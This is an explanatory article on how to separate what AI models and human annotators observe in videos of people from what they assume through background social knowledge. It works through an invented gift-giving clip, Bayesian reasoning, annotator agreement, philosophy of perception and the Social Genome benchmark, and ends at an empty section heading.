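# Separating what AI models see from what they assume when they interpret human behaviour

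## What is seen and what is assumed when a model interprets people

AI models can now watch a video of people and describe what those people feel, want or are doing. Many of these descriptions are social inferences, which are conclusions about something not directly visible, such as an emotion, an intention, a relationship or a breach of good manners. A social inference draws on two sources, perceptual evidence and background social knowledge. Perceptual evidence is what an observer can see or hear in the scene, such as a step back, a raised voice or a spoken sentence. Background social knowledge is what the observer brings to the scene, including cultural expectations, commonsense beliefs about people, and norms, which are shared expectations about how people should behave in a given situation.

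People combine what they see with what they assume so quickly that they rarely notice doing it, and the final answer, whether from a person or a model, seldom shows how much came from each. The proportions matter to anyone who builds or relies on such models. A model that misjudges people because it overlooks what they do needs a different fix from one that sees everything but has mistaken beliefs about manners. A model that guesses well from its beliefs may not appear to need fixing.

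### One clip, four descriptions

An invented clip, about ten seconds long, is enough to work with. A guest at the door hands over a wrapped gift. The host thanks the guest and puts the gift on a side table, unopened. An observer could describe this at four levels:

1. Movement: one person holds out a box covered in patterned paper. Another takes it, says "thank you", turns and lowers it onto a small table. The paper stays on.
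2. Action: a guest gives the host a present, and the host accepts it and sets it aside without opening it.
3. Feeling: the host is not much interested in the present.
4. Manners: the host was rude.

The description of movement is almost all perceptual evidence. A cue is any piece of it that bears on a later conclusion, and the cues here are the spoken thanks, the turn to the table and the intact paper. The paper is a slightly odd cue because nothing happens to it. Many other things also don't happen in the clip, such as anyone sitting down, and the writer mentioned the unopened wrapping only because they know that people open presents. The choice of what to report therefore already depends on a little background knowledge.

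Naming the action takes more than seeing the movement. In *The Interpretation of Cultures*, the anthropologist Geertz (1973) retells an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in which two boys rapidly contract their right eyelids. One has an involuntary twitch and the other is winking at a friend, but a camera would record identical movements. One movement is a wink because a public code makes closing an eye on purpose a signal. Ryle calls a description of the movement alone "thin" and one that includes its meaning "thick". Similarly, a courier delivering a box and a neighbour returning a borrowed dish make the same movement as someone giving a present. Patterned paper suggests a present, but only to an observer who knows what the paper is for. Geertz also passes on Ryle's remark that contracting the eyelid and winking are not two separate things the winker does. Likewise, the host accepts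 the gift in taking the box, so there is no second event that a sharper camera could record.

Naming a feeling makes a claim about the host's mind, and at this point the cues don't settle which claim is right. *Social Signal Bench* (Ravi, Bargum and colleagues, 2026) describes the mapping between cues and social signals as many-to-many, because one cue supports several interpretations, one state can show itself through different cues, and culture and personal style change both. The host's calm turn towards the table fits boredom, but also restraint, shyness, or a pan about to boil over in the kitchen. Real guests also jump from cue to feeling. In *It's not just the gift, but the thought behind it*, a China Daily article by Sun (2015), a man named Rona says of Chinese recipients who leave his gifts wrapped, "It feels like they don't care or they don't like it."

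A judgement about manners also relies on a standard. In *Moral Arguments*, the philosopher Foot (1958) argued that behaviour is rude when it causes offence by indicating a lack of respect. Some behaviour does this naturally, such as pushing someone out of the way, while other behaviour does it only by convention, as in Foot's example of a man who keeps his hat on in someone else's house. If leaving a gift wrapped is rude, it is surely rude only by convention. Nothing in the act itself is disrespectful, so an observer needs a norm to call it rude. The judgement also doesn't depend on the guess about feeling, since a delighted host can breach etiquette and a bored one can behave perfectly.

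### The same cues under two customs

Customs about opening presents differ between countries. *Chinese Culture*, an entry by Scroope and Evason in the online reference work Cultural Atlas, says that people in China do not open a gift immediately or in the giver's presence. The Guangzhou government's *Gift Giving* page explains that opening it in front of the giver makes a person look aggressive and greedy. Scroope's *Dutch Culture*, also in Cultural Atlas, reports that recipients in the Netherlands usually open a gift in front of the giver as soon as they get it.

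One observer sees that the host thanked the guest and left the gift wrapped, assumes that a considerate host leaves a gift wrapped until the giver has gone, and concludes that the host was polite. Another observer, who assumes that a considerate host opens a gift while the giver watches, concludes from the same behaviour that the host was rude. The two disagree about what a wrapped box on a side table indicates, but they can agree about everything in the footage and, since both can accept Foot's definition, about what "rude" means.

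The clip may contain evidence about which custom applies, such as the language the two people speak or whether the guest passes the box with both hands, which Scroope and Evason list as Chinese etiquette. Neither cue is decisive, because a family that speaks Mandarin in Rotterdam might follow either custom or have its own.

Customs are also less uniform than the two-line version suggests, and a model or a person can go wrong by treating a habit as a rule. Evason writes in *American Culture* that Americans tend to open gifts in front of the giver, but may do so at once or later, along with other presents. We can therefore infer very little about an American host from a box left on the gift table at a birthday party. Customs change, too, and a researcher whom Sun interviewed in 2015 said that the Chinese rule against opening gifts immediately was already fading as it merged with Western ways.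 Scroope describes what Dutch recipients "usually" do and does not say that a giver takes offence when they don't, so the etiquette guide alone does not justify the verdict "rude".

### How a model answers a question about a video

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes images, video or sound as well as text. Each channel of information, such as vision, spoken words or tone of voice, is called a modality. Most multimodal models are built around a language model trained on enormous amounts of text. Other components convert images and sound into lists of numbers that the language model can process alongside words, and the model then produces text. Much of its background social knowledge presumably comes from its training text, which includes novels and etiquette guides.

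A model may receive much less information than the clip contains. *PsycheMME* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which tests how models understand people in videos, used the original video and sound wherever a model accepted them. Otherwise, it replaced the video with one still frame per second, up to 64 frames, and the sound with an automatic transcript. With both replacements, the gift clip becomes about ten stills and the words "thank you", with no record of whether the host said them warmly or flatly.

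In a multiple-choice video question, the tester gives the model a clip, a question, a few possible answers and written instructions for replying. The instruction templates in *Social Caption* (2026), for instance, show the answer format with a worked example and come in two versions, one with a timestamped transcript of the dialogue and one without. For the gift clip, the question might be why the host puts the box on the table, with four options: (A) the host does not care for the guest, (B) the host thinks it more polite to open the gift later, (C) the host believes the box is for a neighbour, (D) the host has already opened it and is putting it away. A program compares the model's letter with the reference answer. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the two match, so it does not show why the model chose an answer. Random guessing among four options would get about a quarter of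 the questions right.

### Three ways an answer can mislead

Suppose the clip comes from a home in Guangzhou where the family keeps to the older custom, so that the reference answer is B.

One model chooses D, with the explanation that the host opened the gift. This is a perception error, a wrong inference that began when the model missed or misread a cue. A model trained thoroughly on Chinese etiquette can still make this error, because it applies that training to an event that never took place. The obvious remedy is to improve the model's vision with more frames per second, higher resolution, and more training on what hands do with paper.

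Better vision will not prevent every false description. A model trained on thousands of stories in which people tear open presents might report that a gift has been opened even though it detected the intact paper. *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026) describes this as a competition between a statement that the image supports and one that the model's expectations favour. When the expected statement wins, the model had the correct visual information but did not use it in its answer. Such a model needs training that makes it give more weight to that information, rather than more detailed images.

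Another model describes the scene correctly, including the wrapped box, but chooses A, reasoning that a host who liked the guest would have opened the present. This is a norm error, a wrong inference drawn from correctly perceived cues by applying a wrong, missing or misplaced social expectation. The expectation is wrong if the model assumes that Chinese hosts open gifts at once. It is missing if the model has no information about customs for when to open gifts and falls back on a general idea of how enthusiasm looks. It is misplaced if the model has accurate information about the Dutch custom but applies it in Guangzhou. A sharper picture would fix none of these errors. The model needs better cultural knowledge, and for a misplaced expectation it also needs to work out where the scene takes place or say that the answer depends on the location.

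A third model correctly chooses B, but it would have chosen B without seeing the scene. The question mentions a host, a gift and a side table, one option refers to politeness, and hosts are usually polite to guests. A pattern in a test's wording or construction that gives away the answer is called a shortcut. Some shortcuts have nothing to do with people. For example, if the correct option is usually the longest, a model can learn to pick long options. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that earlier systems for answering questions about pictures relied on the wording of the question and did not use the image. Giving a model every modality at once does not solve the problem. *CogniRoute* (Shen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that access to video, sound and text does not guarantee that a model uses the right evidence.

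Accuracy scores cannot identify a model that answers without using the video, because its answer matches the reference. The model will fail later, on a clip in which the host says "thank you" and drops the box in the bin. The test needs fixing first. The tester can run a blind test, which withholds the video and checks whether the model still gives the same answer. Another option is to add a twin clip in which the host does something else, so that a model relying on one fixed expectation cannot get both questions right.

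Picking the wrong remedy can waste effort and also make a model's score harder to interpret. Teaching a model more about customs should reduce its norm errors, but it also helps the model answer more questions without looking at what it is shown. Either effect would raise its score, so the tester could not tell from the score which had happened.

### Where the reference answer comes from

All of this assumes that annotators have settled on B by watching the clips and recording what they see or infer. Ravi and colleagues use a fairly thorough procedure. Their annotators hold at least a bachelor's degree in behavioural or social science and follow a written guide, which tells them to mark a signal such as hesitation only when there is clear evidence of it. Each annotator first labels a set of calibration videos, and an expert reviews the results individually. At least three annotators then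 label every clip independently, marking when a signal occurs, how intense it is on a scale from 1 to 5, and how confident they are. They rate intensity and confidence separately because a signal can be faint but unambiguous, or strong but hard to read. An expert reviews labels that differ sharply from the other annotators' labels.

Other teams require consensus. Hu and colleagues had five researchers with psychology backgrounds check each question and kept only those that all five approved. This makes the answer key more consistent, but the gift question might well be dropped if one of the five grew up with the other custom. Ravi and colleagues think disagreement among trained people often reflects real ambiguity in the scene, and they keep much of it in the data.

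The usual measure of how well annotators agree is kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. The formula is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed share of cases on which two annotators agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by luck. Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, work through a hypothetical case in which two obstetricians sort 20 recordings of fetal heart rate into normal and abnormal. They agree on 17, or 85%. One of them calls 30% of the recordings abnormal and the other 45%. If both handed out labels at random, but at those same rates, they would agree on "abnormal" in 0.30 × 0.45 = 13.5% of cases and on "normal" in 0.70 × 0.55 = 38.5%, which makes 52% in all. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.69. Put "rude" and "not rude" in place of the medical labels and the sum is the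 same. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. With three or more annotators, researchers most often average over all the pairs.

What counts as a high enough kappa is largely a matter of taste. On Landis and Koch's widely used scale, 0.4 to 0.6 is "moderate" and 0.6 to 0.8 is "substantial", but *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment* notes that Landis and Koch themselves call the cut-offs arbitrary. Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when nearly every case gets the same label. One item in *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist* had 97% agreement but a kappa of 0.027, because chance alone would produce almost as much agreement with such lopsided ratings. Rude hosts are probably rare in most video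 collections, so a low kappa for "rude" could arise in the same way.

Kappa measures whether annotators agree, not whether they are right. Three people who all grew up opening presents as soon as they received them could label a hundred clips from Guangzhou, agree every time on which hosts were rude, and reach a kappa of 1. The answer key would then contain their norm error, and a model would score lower for applying the local custom.

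## Theory: can observation and background knowledge be separated?

Philosophers and psychologists have disputed for decades whether seeing can be separated from assuming. If it can't, we can't say that annotators who write their own custom into an answer key saw the clips correctly and went wrong only in what they assumed. Probability theory is a good place to start because it requires an observer to state every assumption as a number.

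### The gift clip as a calculation

Bayes' rule describes how to revise a probability when new evidence comes in. In its odds form it is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a hypothesis is true before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after considering it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

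Suppose an observer starts with a probability of 0.8 (odds of 4 to 1) that the host is pleased with the gift. The host then sets the gift aside unopened. Where people open gifts at once, a pleased host might do this with probability 0.1 and a displeased host with probability 0.5. The likelihood ratio is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, so the odds fall to 0.8 to 1 and the probability falls to 0.8 / 1.8, or about 0.44. Where people open gifts later, both might set the gift aside with probability 0.9. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the probability stays at 0.8.

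In the example, background knowledge enters both the prior and the likelihood, which reflects what the observer takes a cue to mean. The starting odds of 4 to 1 are a belief about hosts, and so are the figures 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The footage shows only that this host set this gift aside. Matching evidence with the likelihood and knowledge with the prior, which is many people's first instinct, therefore fails to separate the two.

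The two kinds of error from the previous section affect different parts of the calculation. A norm error uses the wrong likelihoods, such as 0.1 and 0.5 in Guangzhou, while a perception error uses the wrong event. For example, where people open gifts at once, an observer who wrongly believes that the host opened the box would use a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 and reach a probability of about 0.88.

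An observer who watches the clip and is right about the later-opening custom ends with a probability of 0.8, the same as someone who never watched it and kept the prior.

The inference is more complicated if the observer doesn't know which custom applies. If both customs are equally likely, the probability of setting the gift aside is 0.5 for a pleased host and 0.7 for a displeased one, and the posterior is about 0.74. Seeing the gift set aside also raises the probability of the later-opening custom from 0.5 to about 0.83, because hosts who follow that custom set gifts aside far more often. So a scene can change the background knowledge that the observer uses to interpret it.

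Researchers can measure one part of this sum in AI models. *FriendBench* (2026) tests whether people and multimodal models can tell if two people in a recording are friends or strangers. The best models match the human crowd on overall accuracy, but they are biased towards answering "stranger", while the human raters are balanced. Signal-detection statistics separate this bias from discrimination, the ability to tell friends from strangers. Correcting the bias would raise a model's accuracy without improving its discrimination. The bias works much like a skewed prior, but the discrimination measure still combines what the model detects with what it takes the cues to mean.

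### Whether people with different beliefs see the same thing

Bayes' rule takes the cue as given. Some philosophers would object to this because "the host set the gift aside" is already a description that somebody had to arrive at. In *Patterns of Discovery* (1958), Norwood Russell Hanson argued that what people see depends on the theories they hold, so that a layman looking at an X-ray tube cannot see what a physicist sees. Philosophers call this the theory-ladenness of observation. In *Two Dimensions of Perceptual Theory Ladenness*, Ishida and Tsugita point out that it covers two claims, one about the judgements people make when they look and one about their perceptual experience. The claim about experience is much harder to establish.

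The usual argument that beliefs affect what people see starts from the fact that many different arrangements of objects would produce the same pattern of light on the eye. The brain needs prior assumptions about the world to settle on one of them, so perception is a kind of inference. If that inference draws on what the perceiver believes, people with different beliefs should see different things.

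In *Observation Reconsidered*, Fodor (1984) accepted that perception is inference but denied that what people see therefore depends on the theories they hold. That would follow only if perception could use everything the perceiver believes. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. On the textbook explanation, the visual system treats the arrowheads as corners in three dimensions, so perception does use some background assumptions. Yet people who know the lines are equal still see them as unequal. Fodor called a process "encapsulated" if it can use only a fixed, limited stock of background information. If perception is encapsulated, two people with opposing theories can see the same thing, as long as those theories lie outside that stock.

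Fodor limited this neutrality to how things look. It does not extend to what people believe after looking, because belief draws on everything a person knows. For speech, Fodor held that a listener can observe that somebody uttered a sentence containing the word "the", but not that the speaker meant to deceive John. By that standard, a guest can hear the host say "thank you" but cannot hear that the thanks are insincere. People also do not all share the same stock of information, since children have to learn the language they hear. A guest who speaks no English would hear the same sounds without hearing them as words.

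Churchland's *Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality* (1988) asked whether encapsulation makes perception neutral at all. In *A Reply to Churchland's "Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality"* (1988), Fodor quotes the charge that encapsulation "does not establish a theory-neutral foundation for knowledge". The charge seems fair if "neutral" means free of assumptions. Everybody's visual system could contain the same built-in assumption, which would lead everybody to agree on the same mistake, as viewers of the Müller-Lyer figure do. Fodor's argument is a better defence of the weaker claim that people who disagree about theories can often agree on what is in front of them.

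Psychologists later studied much the same question with experiments, and many reported that beliefs, moods and desires change what people see. Discover's *cognition and perception are separate after all* gives the examples of a heavy backpack making a hill look steeper and sadness making things look darker. Firestone (2019), in *Précis of “Cognition does not affect perception”*, quotes one writer's verdict that the lines between perception and cognition had become "fuzzy, perhaps even vanishing". Firestone and Scholl (2016), in *Cognition does not affect perception*, argued that none of this evidence holds up. They traced the reported effects to a handful of pitfalls in how researchers had run the studies, and offered a checklist for avoiding them. The backpack case shows why the question is hard to test. A person who says the hill is steeper may be reporting how it looks or how hard it would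 be to climb.

The journal published 34 related commentaries. In *Perception, As You Make It*, Vinson, Abney and colleagues (2017) objected that Firestone and Scholl treat vision as if it worked without context. The dispute remains open, but it matters less for social inference than its intensity suggests. Beliefs may sometimes change how steep a hill looks, as the critics argue, but nobody in this dispute claims that a belief about etiquette makes a wrapped box look unwrapped.

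Evidence about human eyesight does not carry over to AI models, so the question has to be answered separately for them. In many multimodal models, the component that encodes an image runs before the language model and has no access to the user's prompt, so it is roughly encapsulated in Fodor's sense. The language model that writes the description is not encapsulated, because it combines the encoded image with everything it has learned from text. When a tester asks a model to "just describe what you see", the reply is therefore closer to what Fodor calls a perceptual belief than to an observation.

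### Seeing that two people are interacting

In a 1944 study, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people an animation of two triangles and a disc moving around a box. The film contained no faces, bodies or speech, but nearly everyone described characters who chased, fought and hid. This makes it hard to accept that vision delivers only shapes and movements while everything social comes from inference, as a reader might conclude from Fodor's modest examples of observable things.

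McMahon and Isik (2023), in *Seeing social interactions*, argue that the visual system itself recognises the core of a social interaction, which they define as two people acting on or communicating with each other, and whether they are helping or hindering. They exclude mental states from this core, so somebody in a coffee shop can see that a couple is arguing but has to reason about their minds to work out why.

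Some of their evidence comes from tests that psychologists use to identify visual processing. People recognise two bodies better when the bodies face each other than when they face away, and the advantage disappears when the picture is upside down. If each eye receives a different image, people mostly perceive the one that shows an interaction. People can also tell who pushed whom after a glimpse too short for deliberate thought, even while attending to a different task.

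McMahon and Isik also draw on computer models. An older approach called generative inverse planning is close to the Bayesian calculation above. The program simulates how the scene would unfold under different possible goals for each figure, then keeps the goals whose simulations best match what happened. A bottom-up network instead maps visual features straight to a label such as "helping", without representing goals. Standard image networks do this badly, but networks with a built-in tendency to represent relations between figures can match human judgements from visual input alone, with fairly little training.

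The evidence from brain imaging is more mixed. An area towards the back of the brain's temporal lobe responds more to two people interacting than to two people acting independently, and it is distinct from nearby areas involved in reasoning about beliefs. But in one experiment with closely matched photographs, brain recordings did not show whether people were interacting until at least 300 milliseconds after the picture appeared, which is late for a first pass of visual processing. Researchers can also tell helping from hindering using activity in an area that handles reasoning about minds, so the visual area may be receiving this information from elsewhere. In a reply, Grossmann (2023) suggests that the visual skill may develop from earlier top-down processes in infancy.

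If McMahon and Isik are even partly right, a viewer of the gift clip could see one person giving and another taking, and perhaps that the exchange is friendly. There is less reason to think the viewer could see that the object is a present, and less still that someone is being rude. Their account therefore counts more than bare movement as perceptual evidence, but still limits what counts. It also implies that visual judgements can depend on assumptions, since the successful networks needed built-in structure.

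### Splitting accuracy when people judge each other

Psychologists ran into a practical version of the problem in the 1950s. In a typical study, a judge filled out a personality questionnaire as another person would, and researchers scored the judge on how close the guesses came to that person's own answers. Many took the score as a measure of empathy. Cronbach (1954), in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, a technical report that preceded a better-known article of 1955, showed with algebra that the score mixes four things:

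- Elevation: whether the judge uses the same part of the rating scale as people on average.
- Differential elevation: whether the judge can tell who gives higher ratings overall.
- Stereotype accuracy: whether the judge knows how people in general answer each item.
- Differential accuracy: whether the judge knows how a particular person departs from that pattern.

A judge can have excellent stereotype accuracy and no ability to tell people apart. Cronbach also found that trying to tell people apart can backfire. If the judge's average guess is right, the mean squared error is

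s_g² + s_t² − 2 × r × s_g × s_t

where s_g is the spread (standard deviation) of the guesses, s_t is the spread of the true scores and r is the correlation between the two. The error is smallest when s_g = r × s_t. For IQ scores with a spread of 16 and a judge whose guesses correlate 0.4 with the truth, the best spread is only 6.4 points, with an error of 215. Guessing the average for everyone gives an error of 256. A judge who spreads the guesses as widely as the real scores does worst, at 307, despite having some real insight.

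Later work puts this in terms of profiles, meaning a person's pattern of ratings across many traits. Furr (2008), in *A Framework for Profile Similarity*, distinguishes the normative part of a profile, which a person shares with the average person, from the distinctive part. Jeremy Biesanz's Social Accuracy Model (2010) estimates a judge's accuracy on both parts at once. Tissera, Lydon and Human (2022), in *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?*, set out its basic equation, which in shorter notation is

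Y_pti = β0_pt + β1_pt × N_i + β2_pt × D_ti + e_pti

Y_pti is perceiver p's rating of target t on item i. N_i is the average person's self-rating on that item, and D_ti is the target's self-rating minus that average. The slope β1 is normative accuracy, the extent to which the perceiver's ratings follow the average profile. The slope β2 is distinctive accuracy, the extent to which they follow the target's differences from that profile. The intercept β0 sets the general level of the ratings, and e is the residual error.

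An invented example shows why the split matters. Two judges rate a host on five traits, each from 1 to 7. Judge A has never met the host and writes down what people are usually like. Judge B notices exactly how the host differs from other people but doesn't know which traits are common.

| Trait | Average person | Host | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Reliable | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
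| Talkative | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Anxious | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Careless | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Judge A has never met the host, but Judge A's ratings correlate 0.79 with the host's, compared with only 0.61 for Judge B's. Judge A therefore scores higher on a single measure of accuracy. In the equation, Judge A has a normative slope of 1 and a distinctive slope of 0, while Judge B has a normative slope of 0 and a distinctive slope of 1.

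The slopes β1 and β2 do not cleanly separate background knowledge from observation. Tissera and colleagues note that a perceiver may reach high normative accuracy (β1) through general knowledge or by correctly noticing how ordinary the target is. The average profile is also flattering, so a perceiver who simply likes people will score well on it. Distinctive accuracy (β2) is better evidence that the perceiver has learned something about the target, but a perceiver told only that the target is a librarian might correctly guess "less talkative than most" without having observed anything.

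Even a perceiver who observes the target has to interpret the cues. Tissera and colleagues draw on David Funder's Realistic Accuracy Model, in which an accurate judgement takes four steps. The target must show a relevant cue, the cue must be available to the perceiver, and the perceiver must detect it and use it correctly. Failing to detect the cue is a perception error, and failing to use it correctly can be a norm error. Both errors lower distinctive accuracy, so a low β2 could come from either.

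### The same split in language models

Nobody appears to have fitted the Social Accuracy Model to an AI model's judgements of people on video. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) comes closest. It studies language models that predict how particular people will answer survey questions, using a written description of each person (a persona) and no footage. The paper similarly divides each answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from it.

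The models predict average answers well but individual answers poorly. In one set of 133 questions, their average prediction correlated 0.77 with the average human answer. Across four datasets, their predictions explained between 1.8% and 10.8% of the variation in people's deviations from the average. Predicting the average answer for everybody was more accurate than the language model in all four, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on a 100-point scale. Judge A had the same advantage, although here the average came from other participants' real answers.

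People's inconsistency explains only part of the gap. When the same participants answered the same questions about four weeks apart, about 61% of the variation in their deviations was stable, while the model's predictions explained about 5% of that variation.

The personas also illustrate the librarian problem. With an empty persona, one model explained 0.10% of the variation in deviations. Demographic details alone raised this to 2.19%, and a full record of earlier survey answers raised it to 4.44%. Demographics alone were therefore enough for about half of the model's small success at telling people apart.

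Other studies score one trait at a time across many people, which avoids rewarding knowledge of the average person. *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023) compared ratings by users' Facebook friends with the personality scores that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 inferred from the users' profiles. The average correlation was about 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.28 for GPT-4, close to the 0.30 between the friends' ratings and the users' own. This measure gives a model no credit for assigning everyone the same score, but it still rewards accurate stereotypes about age or gender.

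### Low-inference and high-inference measures

Researchers who observe classrooms have long distinguished measures by how much inference they require. Around 1970, the education researcher Barak Rosenshine contrasted low-inference measures, which record specific behaviour such as how often a teacher repeats a pupil's idea, with high-inference measures, in which an observer rates qualities such as clarity or enthusiasm. Both kinds depend on background knowledge, because an observer has to understand the lesson even to recognise that the teacher repeated an idea. But two observers with different views on good teaching should arrive at much the same count of repeated ideas, though they may well disagree about the teacher's enthusiasm.

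For the gift clip, "the host said 'thank you' once" is low-inference, "the host accepted a present" is somewhat higher, and "the host was ungrateful" is high. Observers can easily agree on a count of thank-yous, but the count is weak evidence of gratitude. A study that used only low-inference measures could therefore be very reliable without measuring anything researchers want to know.

Fodor's account suggests a way to place a statement on the scale. He first sketched neutrality as the idea that people with the same perceptual equipment observe the same things, however much their theories differ. A researcher could turn that into a test by choosing annotators who disagree about the relevant custom and checking which labels they still agree on.

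### Versions of the distinction that survive

All evidence involves some background knowledge. People need to know a language to hear its words, and even what a viewer sees in the Müller-Lyer lines depends on assumptions. Background knowledge cannot simply be equated with the prior, and not everything social is inferred.

Observation and background knowledge can still be separated relative to a particular dispute. Fodor observes that working scientists already talk this way, counting a clock reading as an observation as long as nobody doubts the clock. If two people disagree about whether the host was rude, "the host left the gift wrapped" can serve as evidence for both of them. If they disagree about whether the wrapping was intact, they need more basic evidence, such as a close-up of the paper. This version of the distinction fits well with a scale of inference, because people in a dispute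 only have to move down the scale until they reach a description they share.

A tester can also ask how an answer would change if the scene were different and the model's beliefs stayed the same, or the other way round. Twin clips test the effect of the scene. To test the effect of beliefs, a tester can keep the clip and tell the model which custom the family follows, but this test is weaker because the model may ignore what it is told and rely on its training. It often makes no sense to ask what percentage of an answer came from the scene, because the scene's effect can depend on the beliefs. In the calculation above, the same act cut the probability from 0.8 to 0.44 under one custom and left it unchanged under the other.

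## Annotation of single reasoning steps: the Social Genome benchmark

People can explain a judgement step by step and mark the steps that rely on background knowledge, though they can rarely say what percentage of the judgement came from the scene. In *Social Genome*, Mathur, Qian and colleagues (2025) paid people to do this for 1,486 questions about 272 videos. Each explanation is a reasoning trace, the written steps that a person or model gives to support an answer. The traces form a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models with people and with each other.

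### How people wrote and tagged the traces

The videos last about a minute each and show real face-to-face interactions in English. The videos and their multiple-choice questions come from the test portion of an older benchmark, Social-IQ 2.0. Its creators had not released the answers to that portion, so models were less likely to have learned them in training. Mathur and colleagues began with 275 videos and 1,514 questions, and discarded a question if at least two annotators thought more than one option could be right.

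Social Genome recruited its annotators through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. All were adults in the United States who were fluent in English and had finished high school. Each watched two videos and explained the answers to about ten questions in around 25 minutes, or about two and a half minutes per question, including viewing time. They typed one step per row into a spreadsheet. Their instructions were to write five to ten steps "if applicable", starting with low-level observations and moving to higher-level concepts. The spreadsheet highlighted the correct answer in yellow, so annotators already knew the answer they were explaining.

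Every step has two tags. The modality tag records whether the evidence is visual, verbal (the words people say), vocal (how they sound) or "n/a". The external knowledge tag records whether the step draws on knowledge from outside the video. At least two checkers watched the video and reviewed each trace. They corrected small mistakes, such as a "visual" tag that should have been "vocal", and sent careless work back.

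### Where the line falls

Mathur and colleagues use "external knowledge" to mean background social knowledge (norms, cultural expectations and social common sense). They apply this definition strictly in their examples. A woman stepping back with her mouth wide open is a visual cue, but the inference that she is surprised counts as external knowledge because it depends on knowing how surprise might look. A man rapidly raising his voice is only a cue. But if a man raises his arm and the annotator recognises a "high five", the name alone counts as external knowledge, because using it requires familiarity with social gestures. In an earlier preprint, they also counted the interpretation that the gesture was "triumphant".

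In the gift clip, this rule separates movement from action. "One person holds out a box" needs no external knowledge, while "a guest gives the host a present" does. Ryle would probably agree, because a high five differs from a raised arm much as a wink differs from a twitch. McMahon and Isik might object that people can directly see some of what the rule attributes to external knowledge. The rule also seems to exempt language, since it counts the content of spoken words as evidence from the video even though a viewer has to know English to understand them.

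A strict line raises the share of steps that count as knowledge, and it gives very different things the same tag. An annotator would mark "yes" both for knowing what a high five is, which few Americans would dispute, and for believing that polite hosts open gifts at once, which many people in other countries would dispute. The share of "yes" tags therefore doesn't measure how often people relied on a norm that somebody might reasonably reject.

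### What the 5,777 steps draw on

The traces contain 5,777 steps, an average of 3.9 per trace. External knowledge appears in 51% of the steps, visual cues in 44%, verbal cues in 27% and vocal cues in 17%. These shares add up to more than 100% because the two tags record different things, so a step such as "her open mouth shows that she is surprised" can be both visual and knowledge-based.

We can estimate roughly how many steps combine external knowledge with a cue from the video. The three modality shares sum to 88%, so if each step has one modality tag, the remaining 12% are "n/a". Even if all of those are knowledge steps, another 39% of all steps must use external knowledge and also cite a cue. That is at least three quarters of the knowledge steps. Statements about how people behave that cite nothing in the video make up at most 12% of all steps.

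This fits the Bayesian picture, in which background knowledge enters the likelihoods as well as the prior. Annotators seem to have used their background knowledge mainly to interpret particular cues, and only occasionally to make general claims about people.

### Comparing a model's trace with a person's

Mathur and colleagues gave models the same videos and questions, asked for an answer and a tagged trace, and compared each trace with the human one on a dozen measures. Three of the measures concern meaning. A small language model turns each step into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. The similarity of two vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

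cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

A value of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. Similarity-Trace applies this measure to whole traces. Similarity-Step is the average similarity between each model step and the human step closest to it. Similarity-Num Steps is the number of model steps that have a similarity of at least 0.6 to some human step.

Another measure, DifferenceSequence, ignores the wording and compares the order of the tags:

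DS = 1 − d(M, H) / (|M| + |H|)

M and H are the model's and the human's tag sequences, |M| and |H| are their lengths, and d is the smallest number of edits needed to turn one into the other. Adding or deleting a tag counts as one edit, and replacing a tag counts as two because the software treats it as a deletion plus an addition.

Suppose a person and a model explain why the host left the gift unopened, with these tags:

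- Person: visual, verbal, external knowledge
- Model: visual, visual, external knowledge, external knowledge

To turn the model's sequence into the person's, we replace the second "visual" with "verbal" (two edits) and delete one "external knowledge" (one edit). The total is three edits and the two sequences have a combined length of seven, so DS = 1 − 3/7, or about 0.57.

The other measures are the numbers of emotions, kinds of evidence, and visual, verbal, vocal and knowledge steps that the two traces share, and the difference in their lengths.

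None of the tag-based measures depends on whether a step is true. In the example, the person might have written that hosts in this family open gifts later, and the model that polite hosts open gifts at once. These steps would match because both are knowledge steps. A comparatively high sequence score is also easy to get. A model that tags all four of its steps "visual" scores 0.5 against a four-step human trace with two visual steps, and the best average in the study was 0.53. The sequences mix "visual" and "external knowledge" in one list, but Mathur and colleagues do not explain how they include a step that has both tags.

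Similarity-Step has a different problem: it doesn't penalise a model for leaving things out. With no worked examples in the prompt, Video-ChatGPT, an older open model, scored highest even though it answered only 36% of the questions correctly. Trained raters judged none of its sampled traces to be valid reasoning.

Each question also has only one human trace. Two sensible people may notice different things, so their traces might not resemble each other much either. Mathur and colleagues treat Gemini 1.5 Flash's Similarity-Trace score of 0.52 as low against a maximum of 1, but they do not report what one person's trace would score against another's, so it's hard to say how low 0.52 is.

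As a check on the automatic measures, the raters scored 48 model traces for detail, completeness and validity. The measures ranked the models in a similar order to the raters. For Gemini, Similarity-Trace explained about 75% of the variation in how well the raters thought the traces used low-level cues. These results are encouraging, but the sample is small, since the 48 traces came from six models, or eight per model if they were split evenly.

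### Accuracy in 2025 and since

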